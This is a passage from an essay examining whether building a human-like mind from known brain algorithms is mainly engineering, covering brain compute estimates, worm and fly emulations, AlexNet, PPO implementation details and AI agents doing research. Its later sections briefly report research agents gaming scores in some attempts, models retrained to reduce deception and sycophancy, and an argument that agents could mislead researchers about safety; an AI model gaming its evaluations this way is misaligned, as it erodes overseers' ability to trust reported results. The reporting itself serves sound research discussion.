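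Mortality mainly affects learned content. If builders knew the procedure by which people learn, they could run it on ordinary digital chips, pay for the extra electricity and copy the result as often as they liked. The copies could learn from different experiences and pool their changes, which people can't do. By 2023 Hinton thought this advantage might make digital intelligence better than biological intelligence. The evolutionary argument is a bigger problem for premise 2. If the brain's procedures depend on details inside each cell, a faithful copy needs those details too, and the cost of running it rises very quickly.

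### How much computing the brain does

A rough estimate of the brain's computing power starts with synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another. The human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons with perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, which makes 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) to 10¹⁵ synapses. The estimate also depends on how often neurons fire. Carlsmith uses an average of 0.1 to 1 times per second because firing takes energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons fired an average of just 1.8 times per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Older estimates often assumed that every neuron fires more than a hundred times a second, a rate that some neurons can reach.

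When a spike reaches a synapse, it raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage, which a computer can represent with one addition. If 10¹⁴ synapses each receive one spike per second, that is 10¹⁴ operations per second. Across the ranges for synapse count and spike rate, the total runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁵.

One addition per spike may be too simple, because the effect of a spike rises and fades over some milliseconds, neurons combine their inputs in complicated ways, and synapses change as the brain learns. If a spike took a hundred operations instead of one, the top of the estimate would rise to 10¹⁷. Carlsmith considers 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ a plausible range for matching what the brain can do, thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10 per cent. There is no consensus. Published estimates collected by AI Impacts' *Brain performance in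 FLOPS* run from 10¹² to 10²⁸, and the higher ones generally assume that the model must include more of the brain's biology. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 estimates for copying a brain were 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ for the three levels of detail that experts at their workshop found most plausible.

Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, a data-centre chip from 2025, has a published speed of about 5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second and draws up to 1,400 watts. Carlsmith guesses that eight bits would be precise enough for a synapse. With electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the arithmetic alone would cost this much:

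| Operations per second | Chips at full speed | Power | Electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | A fiftieth of one | 28 watts | 0.3 cents |
| 10¹⁵ | A fifth of one | 280 watts | 3 cents |
| 10¹⁷ | 20 | 28 kilowatts | $2.80 |
| 10²¹ | 200,000 | 280 megawatts | $28,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 2 billion | 2.8 terawatts | $280 million |

If the 10¹⁴ estimate is right, the chip's arithmetic is about as energy efficient as the brain's. If 10¹⁵ is right, the brain is about fourteen times more efficient, but the electricity still costs less than a worker's wages. The estimate in the last row would require most of the electricity the world generates. So the energy objection holds for now if the model has to follow the chemistry inside every cell, but not if a model of spikes and synapses is good enough.

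Memory raises the cost of the cheaper rows in the table. If each of 10¹⁴ synapses needs one byte, the model takes up 100 terabytes. A Blackwell Ultra chip holds 288 gigabytes, so storing the model would take about 350 of them, even though one could handle the arithmetic. Running them all at full power would use half a megawatt, or about $50 of electricity an hour. In a large brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, storing all the synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so the program recomputed the brain's anatomy at every step.

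The estimate also leaves out the chips' purchase price and the time needed to move data between them. Most importantly, it leaves out the computation needed to create the program. Carlsmith mentions an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train. A machine that learned like a person would also need years of experience. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, thirty years comes to about 10²⁴ operations, which would take one Blackwell Ultra about six years at full speed. Training a leading language model already takes more operations than that.

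### The worm

Researchers can test on small animals whether spikes and synapses are detailed enough. The best-studied is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which is about a millimetre long and has around 300 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of its wiring, with about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 direct electrical connections and 2,000 connections to muscles. They spent about fifteen years assembling it from several worms, tracing neurons by hand on printed microscope images.

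Two decades later, the computer scientist Peter Kassan complained in *Skeptic* magazine that nobody had turned this map into a working computer model. Several groups have now tried. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews their efforts and distinguishes simulations, which produce the same outputs as the original, from emulations, which do so through the same internal causes. For example, a language model trained on your diary could imitate the way you write, but if asked about a childhood memory you never wrote down, it would probably make one up. An emulation of your brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

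OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, modelled the worm from its ion channels (the gates that let charge in and out of a cell) up to its muscles. Researchers had measured only a few of the channels, so the project borrowed values from other species. The simulated worm could crawl, but signals went only from the neurons to the body, so it could not sense touch.

BAAIWorm, from 2024, closed that loop. Its simulated worm has 136 detailed neurons and 96 muscles, and it swims through simulated fluid, zigzagging towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does. Its builders checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings and estimated the others from similar cells. They didn't know how strong the synapses were or which ones excite and which inhibit, so a program adjusted both until the whole network's activity resembled recordings from real worms.

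By September 2025 no model had reproduced the worm's full behaviour, which includes learning to avoid smells that came with harm. An ordinary computer has enough power to run the whole nervous system, but the worm's modellers lack much of the design, unlike Babbage, who had a design but lacked the hardware.

Some of what the worm simulations lack can't be found in a wiring diagram. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured how others responded, across 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those the wiring suggested, partly because neurons also release neuropeptides, chemicals that reach cells the neurons have no synapse with. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, none of the worm simulations includes neuropeptides. Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms without modelling the biology, and the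 networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. The reviewers calculate that predicting about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

### Flies and fish

The fruit fly has over 400 times as many neurons as the worm, but models of its brain have been surprisingly successful. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) used a new map of an adult fly's brain to model 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses.

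The model is very simple. Each neuron has a voltage that rests at −52 millivolts and drifts back there without input. When a neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of the neurons it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. A neuron that reaches −45 millivolts fires and then resets. Kassan had calculated that simulating the human cortex would take a program 25 million times larger than Microsoft Windows, at one line of code for each synapse, but Shiu and colleagues used the same three equations for every neuron.

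The map doesn't show which neurons excite their neighbours and which inhibit them, so Shiu and colleagues used another team's predictions of the chemical each neuron releases. They took the electrical constants from earlier studies of flies. They set only one number by hand, the strength of a single synapse, choosing it so that a strong taste of sugar would make a known feeding neuron fire vigorously.

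Shiu and colleagues then tested the model on real flies. They used light to switch on 106 types of neuron and watched whether the fly extended its proboscis, the tube it eats with. The model predicted that 11 types would cause this, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types that it predicted would not, 4 did. It was right about 101 types, although always predicting "no" would have been right about 92. Of all 164 predictions that the team could check, 91 per cent were correct, or 84 per cent if the proboscis tests are excluded. When they shuffled the strengths of the model's connections at random, sugar activated the feeding neuron in only 1 simulation out of 100, whereas it had done so in every simulation before the shuffling. The model also correctly predicted that a group of taste neurons, which researchers had linked to an attraction to salt, makes flies less willing to eat.

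The model's simplifications probably explain some of its failures. Its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, so switching on a neuron that inhibits others has no effect by itself. One of the cell types that the model got wrong probably works by inhibiting an inhibitor. Another seems to need neuropeptides, which the model leaves out along with hunger, electrical connections and the shapes of the cells. Shiu and colleagues show that wiring and very crude neurons can explain a reflex such as sticking out the proboscis, but they didn't try to model a fly that learns.

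In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a model of 45,669 neurons from earlier maps of parts of the fly's visual system. The maps did not include how quickly each type of cell responds or how strong its synapses are, which left 734 unknown numbers. Instead of measuring these, they set them by training the network to detect motion in film clips, assuming that this is roughly the circuit's function.

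The researchers trained 50 versions of the network and compared the best ten with the results of 26 earlier studies. Together, the ten correctly predicted whether each of the 32 cell types with a known answer responds more to light getting brighter or darker. They also picked out the fly's known motion-detecting cells. With random numbers in place of the trained ones, the network still did well on brightness but poorly on the direction of motion. So the wiring alone was not enough, and the researchers also had to know what the circuit computes. They had a good idea of this for vision, but it is much harder to say what task to train a model of someone's frontal cortex to do.

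The newest work has produced more data than complete models. In 2025 researchers released a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, which has about 166,000 neurons. Another team recorded around 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish for two hours while it responded to moving patterns. Models trained on these recordings predict neural activity better in the next moment than further ahead, and they don't include the fish's body or the wiring between its neurons. A map of the same fish's brain is due to follow, which will let researchers see how much of its activity the wiring explains. Detailed physical models of a fly's body can walk and fly, but ordinary artificial neural networks provide most of the control.

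Researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters of chips, using simplified neurons and no real human wiring diagram. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre, and by 2025 people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Mapping costs about $100 per neuron in recent zebrafish projects. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost more than $8 trillion, not including the cost of measuring neuropeptides. Builders who knew the algorithms of human thought would not need such a map.

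## Whether putting a known algorithm to work is technical or creative

Builders who knew the algorithms of human thought and could afford the hardware would still have to turn those algorithms into a working system. According to Premise 3, this final step requires technique rather than new ideas.

Work is technical if people already know the goal and the method and can check whether they have succeeded. It is creative if it needs a new idea. Most projects involve both. A baker who wants to make a family's bread in batches of a thousand multiplies the quantities, buys bigger ovens and tastes the result, which is all technical. But if the large batches come out dense and nobody in the trade knows why, someone has to think up an explanation and a remedy, which is creative. Once the remedy is in the recipe, other bakers can use it without needing a new idea.

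Some work falls between technical and creative because nobody knows the method but anyone can check the result. One example is opening a combination lock without the code, which might take a clever idea about the mechanism or only an afternoon of trying numbers.

The main difficulty with premise 3, as with Kurzweil's "principles of operation", is deciding what "known" includes. If an algorithm is known only when every detail needed to implement it has been specified, the engineering claim is true by definition, and we can't use it to estimate how much work will be left when neuroscientists announce that they understand thinking.

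If a known algorithm is only as complete as a recipe a family would write on a card, supplying the missing details might mean trying three oven temperatures, or it might take a discovery about yeast. The claim that building a mind is mainly engineering is interesting only if "known" allows for such gaps. Whether the claim is true then depends on how much is usually missing from the descriptions that scientists call understanding, and how hard the missing parts are to supply. Even the builders of Babbage's engine, who had his drawings, had to correct mistakes in them.

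### From the cat's visual cortex to AlexNet

The best-known case of engineers working from a discovery about the brain began in the late 1950s. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while showing them patterns of light. Many cells fired for a line at one angle but not for lines at other angles. "Simple" cells responded only when the line was in a particular place, while "complex" cells responded to it anywhere in a small region. In 1962 Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell receives signals from several simple cells that respond to the same angle in neighbouring places.

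This is a small piece of an algorithm: look for a line in each place, then report whether any detector found one. It doesn't explain how the brain gets from lines to letters or faces, or how each cell comes to respond most to lines at a particular angle.

Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked for the Japanese broadcaster NHK, had to supply both when he designed the neocognitron, published in 1980. He stacked several pairs of simple and complex layers so that later layers could detect combinations of the features earlier ones found. He also gave the detectors for each feature the same connection strengths at every position, so once the network learned to detect a corner in one place, it could detect it anywhere. Neurons have no known way to copy one another's connection strengths this way. The network learned without labels by strengthening the connections of whichever cells responded most to a pattern.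 It could recognise a few digits even when they were shifted or distorted.

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs kept the layers and the shared connection strengths but trained the network with backpropagation, which other researchers had already developed. This method works backwards from an error in the output to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. LeCun's group trained the network for three days on 7,291 handwritten digits from American post, and it then misread 5 per cent of the 2,007 digits in a separate test.

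AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, made this kind of network famous in 2012. They trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs for about six days, using two graphics cards made for video games. In a competition to name the object in a photograph, AlexNet's five best guesses did not include the right answer 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry.

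| Year | What the builders added | Technique or idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Several pairs of simple and complex layers | Idea |
| 1980 | The same connection strengths at every position | Idea |
| 1980 | A rule for learning without labels | Idea, which LeCun's group replaced |
| 1989 | Training by backpropagation | Existing idea in a new place |
| 1989 | Thousands of real digits and three days of computing | Technique |
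| 2012 | Over a million photographs, with the network split across two graphics cards | Technique |
| 2012 | Neurons that output zero for any negative input, which speeds up training | Old idea, already in the neocognitron |
| 2012 | Dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons in some layers at each training step so that the network can't rely on a few of them | Idea |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Collecting a million labelled photographs was laborious technical work, but Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, had to see that it was worth doing when most researchers were working on better algorithms.

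If Hubel and Wiesel's account counts as understanding how the cortex sees, this history is evidence against premise 3. Fifty years passed between the wiring they proposed and AlexNet, and several of the additions were new ideas. A defender can rightly answer that Hubel and Wiesel understood only the first few steps of vision, but neuroscientists may well announce that they understand thinking when their understanding is similarly incomplete.

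In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network and separated the effect of later ideas from that of growth in computing power. Training took about 90 seconds on a laptop instead of the original three days. Newer methods such as dropout removed about 60 per cent of the errors without more data, but Karpathy expected much further improvement to require more data and a larger network. LeCun's group had declined to describe how they chose the connections between two of the layers, so Karpathy had to devise his own scheme.

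### What the formula leaves out

Missing details can matter more than the published algorithm. The clearest evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. If one round of learning changes the policy too much, the experience it learned from no longer applies, and performance can collapse.

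Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), from 2015, limits the change with an expensive calculation. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from 2017, uses a cheaper formula. For each action the program tried, it tries to increase

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and A is how much better the action turned out than expected. "Clip" moves ρ to the nearest value between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose A is 2, ε is 0.2, and an update raises an action's probability from 10 to 15 per cent. Then ρ is 1.5, so the first product is 1.5 × 2 = 3 and the second is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The formula takes the smaller number, so raising the probability above 12 per cent doesn't increase the result.

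In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tested the widespread belief that clipping made PPO better than TRPO. They found nine other features in the standard PPO code that the original article had left out or barely described. For example, the code divides rewards by a running measure of how much they vary, caps extreme sensor readings, and sometimes lowers the learning rate during training. They then trained simulated robots using each algorithm with and without such details. The table gives the average total reward.

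| | Two-legged walker | One-legged hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without the details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

The details improved both algorithms on every robot, and generally made more difference than the choice of algorithm. On the humanoid, the older algorithm with the details did best. Clipping also failed to keep ρ within its limits. Each round starts with ρ at exactly 1, so clipping doesn't affect the first step, which can push ρ past the limits.

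*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises the study as showing that PPO does just as well without clipping. This is about right for the hopper and the humanoid, but the walker's reward was 13 per cent lower without it. The survey also mentions later work that listed 37 details needed to reproduce PPO's results on Atari games.

One such detail is how a programmer handles the end of a trial when using the temporal-difference formula, the one that matched the dopamine recordings. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 point per step, and each point counts for 0.99 times as much as the one before (γ = 0.99). A robot that never falls can then expect a total worth 100 points. Programmers usually stop a trial after a fixed number of steps, and the same formula gives different results depending on how they treat the stop. If they treat it as a pause, the prediction error at the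 last step is 1 + 0.99 × 100 − 100 = 0. If they treat it like a fall, after which there is nothing to earn, the error is 1 + 0 − 100 = −99, and the program wrongly learns to expect fewer points from walking well.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general account of the field, concludes that the implementation is part of the algorithm. That is sensible advice for a programmer, but it brings back the first sense of "known", because if every implementation detail belongs to the algorithm, hardly anyone who had read only the PPO article knew PPO.

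These results are evidence against the idea that a formula is enough, but they don't weaken premise 3 much. None of the nine details needed a new theory, and most are ways of keeping numbers in a convenient range. When Engstrom and colleagues tested PPO without clipping, they found good settings by having a computer try many combinations. Trial and error worked because every attempt by a simulated robot ends with a score.

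### Ideas that only pay off at scale

Builders can also have the right algorithm but benefit little from it because their machine is too small. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training AI models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested the main innovations on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest came from replacing LSTMs, which read a text one piece at a time and keep a running memory, with transformers, which can compare all the pieces of a passage with one another. The advantage of transformers grows with the amount of computing, so training became tens of thousands of times more efficient for builders of the largest models, but improved far less for small builders.

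*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with two formulas. Let A be the quality of the available algorithms and T the computing power used for training. Economists usually assume that an AI system's capability is A × T. An extreme version of the new finding would be min(A, T) × T. With T at 10, improving the algorithms from 10 to 1,000 raises capability from 100 to 10,000 under the first formula. Under the second, capability stays at 100, because the better algorithms help only if computing power also increases.

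This may not be inevitable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that researchers found algorithms suited to large machines because they kept getting larger machines. Either explanation fits Sutton's argument that methods able to use more computing power tend to work best in the long run.

Building bigger machines is mostly technical work, which in one way supports the engineering claim. But that claim assumes that the ideas come before the machines. Gundlach and colleagues point out that limits on computing make efficiency gains harder to discover as well as harder to use. A team with the correct algorithm for human learning might test it on a small machine, see nothing special and move on.

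### Giving AI agents the description

A more direct test of premise 3 is to give someone a written description of a method and see whether they can make it work. In 2025 two groups did this with AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code over many steps.

Starace and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, asked AI agents to reproduce 20 recent machine-learning papers without looking at the original code. They worked with the papers' authors to divide the reproductions into 8,316 small requirements, such as including a certain step in the code or producing the reported result. The best agent in the main comparison, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned 21 per cent of the marks. They also recruited eight people who had, or were studying for, doctorates in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best human attempts reached 41 per cent after 48 hours of work, compared with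 27 per cent for OpenAI's o1. At first o1 was ahead because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but the people overtook it after about a day.

A cheaper version of the test marks only the code, without running it. With the same agent design, o1 scored 43 per cent on the code-only version and 24 per cent on the full one. Writing code that matches the description is much easier than getting the described result. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), which uses the code-only version, tries to supply some of the missing knowledge by collecting methods and code from related papers. Finding such details in other people's papers is technical work, though tedious.

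*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) is based on a contest in which hobbyists and researchers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. Some of their improvements were new ideas, such as a new rule for adjusting the network's values, and others were routine adjustments, such as padding a table so that its size suited the chip. For each of 19 improvements, Zhao and colleagues gave an agent the previous record-holder's program and asked for a faster one. They could add hints in the form of pseudocode (an outline of the program's steps), a description in words, or a short paper.

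Matching the human record counts as recovering 100 per cent of the speed-up. The agents recovered no more than about a fifth without hints, and less than half even with the best hints. Since the hints gave away the idea, the agents failed mostly at the part that premise 3 calls technique.

Those results come from models of early 2025, and by 2026 AI researchers were relying on agents to do this kind of work. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) wanted to measure how well models design experiments, so he had a separate AI agent write and run the code for all of them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents research ideas written by people. The agents had to implement each idea faithfully, filling in whatever its author had left unspecified, before trying to improve on it. Neither study scored the implementation separately,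 but both would have been pointless if the agents had implemented ideas as unreliably as the earlier models did.

### When the AI has the idea

The claim that building a mind from known algorithms is mainly engineering assumes that creative work is scarce and that money can buy technical work. Recent results in mathematics cast doubt on that division.

Suppose a company wants to connect four towns by cable. The possible links are A–B for £1 million, B–C for £2 million, A–C for £3 million and C–D for £4 million. The cheapest network, which computer scientists call a minimum spanning tree, uses A–B, B–C and C–D, for £7 million. It leaves out A–C because those towns are already connected. Taking the links in order of price, lowest first, and skipping any that would close a loop always finds the cheapest network, but sorting a long list of links is slow. Ideally, doubling the size of the network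 would only double the work.

Researchers already had one minimum spanning tree algorithm that came extremely close to linear time, and another that reached it by making random choices. On 23 November 2026, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) presented one that runs in linear time without random choices. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that finding such an algorithm had been a huge open problem for decades, and that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on it. He reports that Khanna and his co-authors wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own work was to check the argument carefully, then simplify and clarify it.

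The roles were less separate in another paper from that month, on using many computers in parallel to find a nearly shortest network connecting a set of points. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) contains two theorems whose underlying ideas the researchers developed in discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra, and they then verified everything themselves.

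The AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems, doesn't seem to be just a recombination of familiar tricks. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. When she read OpenAI's proof in October 2026, she found a strange construction unlike the ones specialists had been using. She also found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, and its citations often irrelevant.

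First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, found a similar imbalance that month. It gave each system ten problems and 24 hours, with no human help, and thirty experts marked the answers. A system built around GPT-6 Astra solved nine, and Astra by itself solved seven. But the reviewers judged that only four of Astra's ten answers cited earlier work adequately, although references are the part a professor would normally give to a student while keeping the proof.

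Mathematical proof is unusual in that people or software can check every step. Chen and colleagues studied a messier subject where success can still be scored. They used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to retrain small language models that had ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw its scores on several tests, and tried again. Another test, hidden from the agents, checked whether the improvement was real.

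The best methods reduced all ten habits, including on the hidden tests and on larger models. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for reducing seven of the habits from 28 experienced safety researchers, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic says the agents achieved 85 per cent of the possible improvement and the human researchers 20 per cent. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

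Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unequal. The human researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents' methods also weren't particularly original, and 98 per cent of those for sycophancy followed the same published approach. When Chen and colleagues required more novelty on two of the habits, later safety checks showed a large improvement on one and a decline on the other. Much of the agents' success therefore came from trying known kinds of method quickly, for about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a human researcher.

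Scores can also be misleading. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran the same method to try to get a better result by chance.

### Choosing without a score

Researchers also have to decide what is worth trying before anyone has a result. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers rated AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings. Models were then given 92 pairs of proposals and had to pick the one the researchers preferred in each. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and almost all the models scored too close to that to be distinguished from chance. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol,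 which were among the best models on general tests of agentic work.

The test is limited because it measures agreement with experts, and nobody knows which proposals would have worked. The experts' estimated agreement with each other was only 53 per cent before they talked. The 77 per cent applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because the experts had felt confident and scored the proposals far apart. With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points in either direction.

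Other tests of research judgement suggest that models do better once someone has chosen the problem. In TasteVal, models designed experiments for eight fixed problems in AI research. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human experts with less than half the computing, although the uncertainty is large. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI proposals with the papers researchers later published, and finds that the models predict the broad directions well but do far worse on concrete approaches. This comparison is weaker evidence, because a good idea might be one that nobody else had.

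How hard a task is now depends more on whether its result can be checked quickly and reliably than on whether the work is technical or creative. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, makes a similar distinction about safety research. People can give even an AI they don't fully trust the task of raising a number, but they still have to decide which numbers are worth raising. Where no good number exists, mistakes may go unnoticed. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents could convince researchers that a dangerous system is safe even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone.

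Premise 3 is probably false as stated, because the history of AlexNet suggests that a description good enough to count as understanding can still leave out several important ideas. But finding those ideas need not take decades if agents can try hundreds of candidates and measure each one. Builders could test many parts of a mind this way. For example, they could compare a learning procedure's vocabulary with that of real two-year-olds, much as the fly researchers compared their model with real flies.

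Other parts would be slow to check. The agents in Chen's study needed about half an hour of training to test an idea, and Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on problems that only appear over days of work. A flaw in how a system learns from experience might not show until the system had had the equivalent of several years of schooling. To test whether it had good judgement about which questions are worth asking, the builders would have to compare it with human experts, who often disagree about that.

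## Capable machines built without knowing how humans think

The engineering claim applies only if researchers already know the algorithms of human thought. They don't, but developers have built widely capable machines anyway. Large language models come from a general learning procedure and large amounts of data and computing.

In one step of training, a network might be given the words "she poured the tea into the", which are followed by "cup" in the training text. The network gives a probability to every piece of text in its vocabulary, and "cup" gets 20 per cent. The error is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, which here is 1.61. Backpropagation then calculates which way to change each value in the network to make "cup" more likely, and the training program moves each one slightly in that direction. If "cup" now gets 30 per cent, the error has fallen to 1.20.

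Nothing in this training step refers to grammar, memory, planning or everyday human behaviour. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a 2024 family of models, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of thirteen, so the models received around a hundred thousand times more language. Children also see and touch things, but the size of the gap suggests that they learn language by a different procedure.

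Many developers then add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes many attempts at a maths problem, a program marks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The developers don't have to know how a mathematician would find the solution.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, who helped to invent temporal-difference learning, defended this general route before language models became famous. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use a lot of computing had outperformed methods built on human knowledge by a large margin.

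Sutton argues that researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed. During one project it more or less is, so the best way to improve a program is to add what experts know. But computing keeps getting cheaper. Suppose a grandmaster's advice improves a chess program as much as ten times more computing would, and the computing a given sum buys doubles every two years. A plain search program would then reach the same strength in less than seven years, for the same money. The program with the grandmaster's advice could use the cheaper computing too, but Sutton says built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make this harder.

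Deep Blue won at chess in 1997 by massive search, and researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game complained that people don't play that way. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In Go, the version of DeepMind's AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had first learned to imitate moves from human games. A year later, AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After three days, it beat the 2016 version 100 games to 0.

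Sutton also argues that the contents of minds, such as ideas about space, objects and other people, are endlessly complex because the world is. He therefore wants programmers to build in only the methods for finding such things out: "We want AI agents that can discover like we can".

Sutton's argument conflicts less with the engineering claim than it first appears to. He objects to building in "how we think we think", and a grandmaster's account of how they choose a move may be wrong. None of his examples involves a team that had the real human algorithm and lost. A procedure that lets machines discover "like we can" might even be one of the algorithms neuroscientists are looking for.

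The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in a post called *A Better Lesson*, that the successes still depended on human ingenuity. One example is the design that AlexNet inherited from Fukushima, which Sutton's essay mentions as one of the few ideas that modern vision systems keep. The machine-learning researcher Max Welling pointed out that games are a special case because a program can generate an unlimited number of them. Data on a rare disease, by contrast, is limited by the number of patients.

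Both objections seem right, so the lesson is a matter of degree. Every learner needs some inductive bias, but Sutton's examples suggest that a little, combined with a lot of data and computing, achieves more than most experts expected.

### Sutton's doubts about language models

Many developers treated the success of language models as proof of the bitter lesson, but Sutton disagreed. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that these models learn what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what will happen if it does something. A model doesn't change when it predicts a reply wrongly. It also has no goal in the world, and Sutton thinks that without a goal there is no right or wrong thing to say.

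Patel answered that imitation could be a starting point. A model trained on a lot of mathematics will sometimes solve a hard problem, which gives reinforcement learning a correct solution to reward. He added that people imitate too. According to the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, nobody in the Arctic could work out alone how to find, kill and safely prepare a seal, so each generation copies its elders. Sutton accepted the example but called such learning a small addition to trial and error, and said that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

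By 2026 he had softened a little. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a conversation with Sutton and a former student, he calls language models an amazing scientific breakthrough and estimates that fluent language makes up 20 or 25 per cent of intelligence. He regards them as both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, because they made it possible to use enormous amounts of computing but get their knowledge from human writing, which is finite.

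Developers try to get round this limit with synthetic data, meaning examples that computers generate. Javed objects that people still decide which examples are good. If you wanted a drone that navigates by echoes like a bat, you would have to hire experts to work out the right training data, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need the experts.

Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton says current deep learning needs "fundamentally new ideas" and argues that generative AI can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own outputs.

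This no longer holds as a general statement. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis that an internal Claude model discovered. But Sutton had told Patel that mathematics is different, because a program can compute the consequences of its assumptions, while the consequences of actions in the physical world must be learned. His doubts apply much more strongly to a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen than to a program working on a proof.

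### Replay in rats and in game-playing networks

Neuroscience did contribute to some of these machines, and memory replay is one example. The hippocampus, a part of the brain needed to form new memories, contains "place cells" that each fire when a rat is in a particular spot. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that place cells which fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again while it slept. Later recordings found whole routes replayed in order, much faster than the rat had run them. In 2009 a group in Paris interrupted the bursts of activity in which replay happens, and the rats learned a maze more slowly.

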